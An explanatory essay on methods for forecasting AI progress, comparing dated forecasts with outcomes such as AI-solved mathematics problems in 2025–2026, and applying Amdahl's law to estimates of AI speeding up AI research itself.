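At the start of 2025, language models had not settled any famous open problem in mathematics, but less than two years later they had settled several. Forecasters had to work mostly from scores on solved problems and guess how much harder the unsolved ones would be.

### Four ways to forecast

The simplest forecasting method extends a line through past benchmark scores. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3 set a record of 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro set one of 158.6 in March 2026, a rise of about 13 points a year. Extending this trend gives a date for any future score, but it doesn't show what a model with that score could discover. The rate of progress can also change. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently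 because of models that reason at length before answering.

Another method adds an allowance for what the tests leave out. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress. Its *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. One estimate extends the trend in METR's "time horizon", the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured in human working time. The other starts with the expected date when AI systems will reach the top of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to get from there to real work.

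The allowance is a guess, because nobody has a way to measure what the tests omit. Critics also objected that forecasters tend to find new gaps once AI systems close the first ones. The time-horizon method has a similar weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they didn't know what time horizon an AI system would need to automate a company's coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

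A third approach is to reason from first principles instead of current abilities. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued that extrapolating trends works well for tasks AI can already do a little, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. For those, the human brain at least proves that a solution exists. Developers could already match the brain's computing power and, on most tasks, the data a person learns from, but they still lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil put an upper limit of 10^45 operations on the search for one, based on how much useful computation evolution could have done. He estimated that AI developers had so far used between 10^26 and 10^30.

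If the answer is equally likely to turn up within each further factor of ten in computing, starting from 10^30, there are 15 such factors to go. Erdil expected total computing to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 and gives a 20% chance of success. He halved this to allow for errors in the model and called the resulting 10% conservative. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the chances are spread evenly over factors of ten. But the same reasoning led him to expect that AI would reach human level in science relatively early, because evolution has had little reason to make people efficient at it. In mathematics, that expectation has held up better than the opposite view, that a need for scientific skill protects a job from automation.

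Forecasters can also ask experts. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on other subjects, how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple. That would mean a two-year period before 2029 with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

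They were then asked to suppose certain test results.

Assuming that AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median forecasts became 20.5% and 18%. Assuming that they beat people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks hardly changed anyone's forecast, partly because many participants already expected it. One participant wrote that novelty and open-ended planning seemed important for speeding up AI research and that RE-Bench didn't capture them. With 18 participants, a few different answers could shift the medians, but the superforecasters evidently gave much more weight to open-ended work than to a high score on fixed tasks.

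### How earlier forecasts turned out

The table compares some dated forecasts with what happened. SWE-Bench Verified is a benchmark of programming tasks.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 (AI 2027) | April 2025 | 74.5% |
| 88% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of 2025 (median of a survey) | 2025 | 81% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 8% (Paul Christiano), at least 16% (Eliezer Yudkowsky) | November 2021 | Happened in July 2025 |
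| AI speeds up AI progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026: under 4% (AI Futures Project's most aggressive model) | August 2026 | About 1.7 times, by an estimate based on METR's work at Anthropic |

The two benchmark forecasts were too high, and the other two gave low odds to things that happened. Four forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, and Epoch AI found that the same survey underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether a probability was right. The olympiad result, for example, favours Yudkowsky's figure over Christiano's by only two to one.

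The AI Futures Project's record shows how quickly assessments of AI progress can change. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the project's forecasters, gave even odds that an AI researcher so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it would arrive before 2029. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect such an AI researcher in 2027.

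People who knew mathematics well, Fortnow among them, did no better. In an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, Epoch AI still discussed whether AI could ever solve a Millennium Prize problem, and AI settled one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in the autumn of 2026. Terence Tao said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that teams of people and AI systems would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", but he gave no date, so nobody can score that forecast.

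### Why had models that knew so much discovered nothing?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent years asking guests why language models had made no discoveries. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reprints a version in which he says that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice, for instance, that two known facts about a symptom together suggest a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen recalled his 2023 answer, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them", but found it less convincing by February 2025. Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer. He was still discussing the question in April 2025, with Kokotajlo and the writer Scott Alexander on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

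Cowen's answer was partly right. Most of OpenAI's October 2026 results came from a single prompt, so people had to do little more than ask. But the models had also improved since October 2025, when GPT-5 found only old solutions to Erdős problems.

Patel's comparison with a person also assumes that anyone who remembers two facts will connect them, but Gick and Holyoak's students mostly didn't until they got a hint. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and considering them all at one pair a second would take a person almost 16,000 years. Knowing more facts makes this search more promising but also longer, so a model needs either a good way to choose which pairs to try, or a lot of computing and a fast way to check the results.

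Patel (2026) wrote in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. Mathematics was a large part of the reason he changed his mind. He writes that models could barely solve any problems in a school contest in 2024, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He describes these discoveries as "search-and-match", connecting ideas from many fields with great persistence, and says he had once wondered why models couldn't do this.

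### Distilled ideas and the ability to produce them

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who writes about the nature of intelligence, offers a deeper reason for doubt. Text contains ideas that people have already worked out through experience, argument and failed attempts. A model trained on text acquires many of those ideas, but in his view it lacks most of what produced them. People who judge a model by its knowledge will therefore overrate it, because in a person the same knowledge would suggest an ability to form new concepts. Unlike Zahavy's argument, his doesn't depend on physical experience.

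Benson-Tilsen has been reluctant to name a single test, since a determined person can usually find a trivial way to pass it. For example, a short program could print thousands of definitions, a few of which might be useful. He has said he would be impressed if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature. He would think advanced AI was much closer if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them. He once suggested removing every trace of angular momentum from a model's training data and testing whether the model could learn the idea from a few examples, but later called the proposal confused. Concepts develop over a long time and overlap with others, so it isn't clear what a tester would have to remove.

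The proofs of 2026 count against a strong version of this view. The code in the Unique Games proof, for example, had no known precedent. But Benson-Tilsen had already conceded that models might form some concepts in a limited way, especially where feedback is quick. A construction used in one proof is also different from a concept like curvature, which mathematicians have used for centuries in problems its inventors never considered. It will probably take a few years to learn whether researchers will use any of the 2026 constructions in new problems.

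Benson-Tilsen's critics doubt that the ability to invent new concepts matters so much. Some think creativity consists mostly of combining existing concepts, so better search will look like invention. Others point out that people rarely invent powerful new concepts either, and that a system could transform the world by using existing ones well. So even if Benson-Tilsen is right about what models lack, a forecaster who relies on him could be wrong about how much they will discover.

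### Whether test scores foretold the discoveries

If discoveries followed high scores after a steady delay, forecasters could predict them by adding that delay to the date of the score. The table shows the delay from four high scores to two early results: the first Erdős problem that hobbyists solved with GPT-5.2 Pro (4 January 2026) and OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture (20 May 2026).

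| High score | Date | Time to the Erdős problem | Time to the unit distance result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.8% on AIME 2024 (DeepSeek-R1) | January 2025 | 11 months | 16 months |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (GPT-5.2 Pro) | December 2025 | 24 days | 5 months |
| 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 | 8 months too late | over 3 months too late |

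The delay between a high benchmark score and the first notable discovery ranges from 16 months to below zero, meaning the discovery came first. It depends on the benchmark and on which discovery counts as the first notable one. Easy tests gave an early warning but didn't show when discoveries would start. Somebody who waited for a nearly perfect score on the hardest test would have missed the start. That isn't surprising, because a model can make news by solving one open problem but has to solve nearly all of the benchmark's problems to score 97.6%.

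The index showed no threshold either. Its record score rose gradually, from 153.1 in November 2025 to 155.1 in December, 156.2 in February and 158.6 in March. Models began to solve open problems during this rise, and nobody had predicted at what score they would.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends instead tracking how well a model predicts text before any further training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct token, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then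 to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

The difference between scores of 40% and 47% doesn't sound large enough to separate GPT-4 from a model that can overturn conjectures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, so perplexity captures almost none of what reinforcement learning added in between. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning, although he calls the measure an excellent research tool.

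### When only part of the work gets faster

Even a correct forecast of when AI will find good ideas doesn't give the speed of research, because a project also includes work that better ideas don't shorten. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers in 1967. If a fraction f of a project becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

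Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 30 of them spent finding ideas. Making that part 100 times faster cuts it to 0.3 weeks but leaves the other 70 unchanged, so the whole project goes 1.4 times faster. If finding ideas takes 90 of the 100 weeks, the same improvement cuts the project to 10.9 weeks, which is 9.2 times faster.

| Share of the project that gets faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
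|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

How good the AI is hardly matters in the first row of the table. A clinical trial that takes years is near the top, and mathematics with a proof checker is near the bottom.

The formula assumes that the remaining work doesn't change. This assumption is often too pessimistic, because better ideas can reduce the number of experiments. It can also be too optimistic, because a large number of new ideas may require more checking than before.

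### Forecasts for AI research itself

AI research matters more to forecasters than other fields do, because better AI could speed up the research that produces the next AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speedup from AI. By the formula, AI must then have taken over work that used to take at least 41% of the total time, even if it does that work instantly.

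Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. If that work had taken no time, the total speedup would have been only 1.35. So either AI also saves a lot of time on work that people lead, the share of work differs from the share of time, or one of the estimates is off. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup from 1.3 to 3.

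OpenAI's figures seem to show an acceleration too. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. Pachocki thinks that an avalanche of advances in this kind of training, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

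It isn't clear that AI caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power at once. If so, the fast rate should not last. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a similar doubt about speedups on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and both may have sped up because the companies started using reinforcement learning on a large scale. No one credited AI assistants with the first speedup, because they weren't good enough yet.

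The measures also give conflicting results. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity broke its trend while two broader measures of capability didn't. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, and to go even further. He quotes Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it even less than mathematicians do, because mathematicians want to understand something, whereas a company mainly wants a training method that works. On this view, the company's question is already chosen, few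 new concepts are necessary, and an experiment shows whether an idea helps. One piece of evidence against him is METR's August review, which found no clear acceleration in the time needed to train a small language model, a target of this kind.

Ege Erdil, who made the 2025 calculation about the brain and now works at Google DeepMind, is more cautious, with a median date of 2040 for full automation in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving AI with a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that this feedback will produce an explosion of progress within three years, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

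They make different assumptions about checking ideas. Finding an idea for a better training method may soon take very little effort, but testing it means training a model, which takes computing power. Erdil describes the explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speedup. By the formula, that is possible only if the work AI can't shorten is at most 5% of the present total. If waiting for experiments made up 20% of the total and AI couldn't shorten it, the speedup could be at most 5-fold.

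Those who expect an intelligence explosion think that AI will also shorten the experiments by choosing them better and running them on smaller models. But small tests can mislead. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who could do only the small run might discard the method. Davidson thinks this effect is probably too small to prevent an explosion, given how companies are likely to measure their progress, and has asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.
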